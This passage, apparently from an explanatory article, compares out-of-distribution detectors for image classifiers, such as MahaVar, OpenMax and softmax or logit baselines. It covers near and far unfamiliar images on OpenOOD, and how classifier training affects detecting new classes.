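| With both (MahaVar) | 88.6% |

MahaVar uses much less of the semantic pattern than OpenMax does. Its score stays the same if the distances to the great white and baseball classes are swapped, as long as neither is the predicted class. The score measures whether one class stands out, not whether related classes are close. MahaVar's success therefore supports the idea that feature geometry reveals unfamiliar images, but it isn't evidence that detection depends on relations between particular classes.

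### Results for near and far images

Kim and Yoon compared detectors on OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark, using ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B networks trained on ImageNet. The near images came from SSB-Hard and NINCO, and the far images came from iNaturalist (nature photographs), a set of textures, and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). The figures below are averages over the three networks and the datasets in each group. The last two columns show how many unfamiliar images each detector accepts when set to accept 95% of known ones.

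| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Accepted, near | Accepted, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 74.8% | 84.7% | 78% | 58% |
| Highest logit | 71.2% | 82.7% | 79% | 56% |
| Neural-collapse detector with length filter | 75.7% | 91.5% | 78% | 43% |
| ViM | 76.1% | 92.5% | 77% | 40% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2% | 86.2% | 79% | 52% |
| Müller and Hein's version | 78.5% | 93.9% | 70% | 32% |
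| MahaVar | 80.0% | 94.4% | 67% | 30% |

Feature geometry helps much more with far images than with near ones. The neural-collapse detector improves on softmax by almost 7 points for far images but by only 1 point for near ones. MahaVar does best in both groups but still accepts two thirds of near images. On SSB-Hard, the hardest set, it accepts 76%, compared with 83% for softmax. On iNaturalist, it accepts 16%, compared with 52%.

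Results varied widely between networks, which the averages don't show. On ResNet-50, SCALE and ASH-S, which modify the feature vector before calculating a score, did best of the detectors in the main comparison. On Swin-B, their average AUROC fell to 63.6% and 23.2%, respectively. A value below 50% means that ASH-S generally rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than known ones. MahaVar was more consistent, although several other recent methods also narrowly beat it on ResNet-50.

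Results on smaller datasets varied less. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 89.9% for softmax and 91.1% for MahaVar, while a detector based on an image's nearest training examples reached 91.8%. For CIFAR-100, MahaVar did best with 83.8%, compared with 78.7% for softmax.

Choosing α for MahaVar also requires some unfamiliar images. The best values for ImageNet were between 0.05 and 0.1, depending on the network. On the tuning images, raising α to 0.2 reduced ResNet-50's AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. A variant without α did about as well as the tuned version on this network (88.4% compared with 88.2%), but Kim and Yoon have no comparable theoretical guarantee for it.

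### Would a better classifier be enough?

Vaze and colleagues (2021) argued that much of the apparent progress in detecting new classes came from comparing specialised methods with poorly trained classifiers. They found that networks more accurate on known classes also tended to be better at detecting new ones. With improved training, an ordinary classifier that used only its highest logit to detect new classes matched or outperformed more complicated methods on several standard benchmarks. A leading specialised method also benefited from improved training, but then differed little in performance from the ordinary classifier.

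Bisgin and colleagues' results support part of this argument. The highest logit had a better AUROC than OpenMax for both distant and similar classes, and it doesn't require MAVs or Weibull curves. Researchers should therefore compare a new detector with both the logits and the softmax probabilities of a well-trained classifier.

Accuracy on known classes doesn't determine how well a network detects new ones. Bisgin and colleagues' two ordinary networks were almost equally accurate, at 67.8% and 68.3%, but when the highest logit was used to detect unknown classes, the AUROC was 0.97 for the network tested on distant classes and 0.85 for the one tested on similar classes. The similarity of the unknown classes probably accounts for much of this difference, although the two networks had also learned different sets of dogs.

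Training can also improve detection without making a network much more accurate. Bisgin and colleagues trained another network on all the dogs and taught it to give every dog class equal probability when shown other four-legged animals. Its accuracy was 68.4%, nearly the same as before, but the AUROC for detecting vehicles, devices and food from its highest softmax probability rose from 0.88 to 0.97.

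Such training helps most with the classes used as examples of the unknown. In the test with similar classes, it raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.92 for new photographs of those example classes, but only from 0.77 to 0.82 for classes the network had never seen. It can therefore be much more useful when the designer knows what kinds of irrelevant images to expect.

MahaVar, which uses feature geometry, also outperformed simple scores on ImageNet. Across Kim and Yoon's three networks, the highest logit had an average AUROC of 78.1%, below even the highest softmax probability at 80.8% and more than 10 points below MahaVar. All the detectors used the same trained networks, so differences in classification accuracy can't explain the gap.
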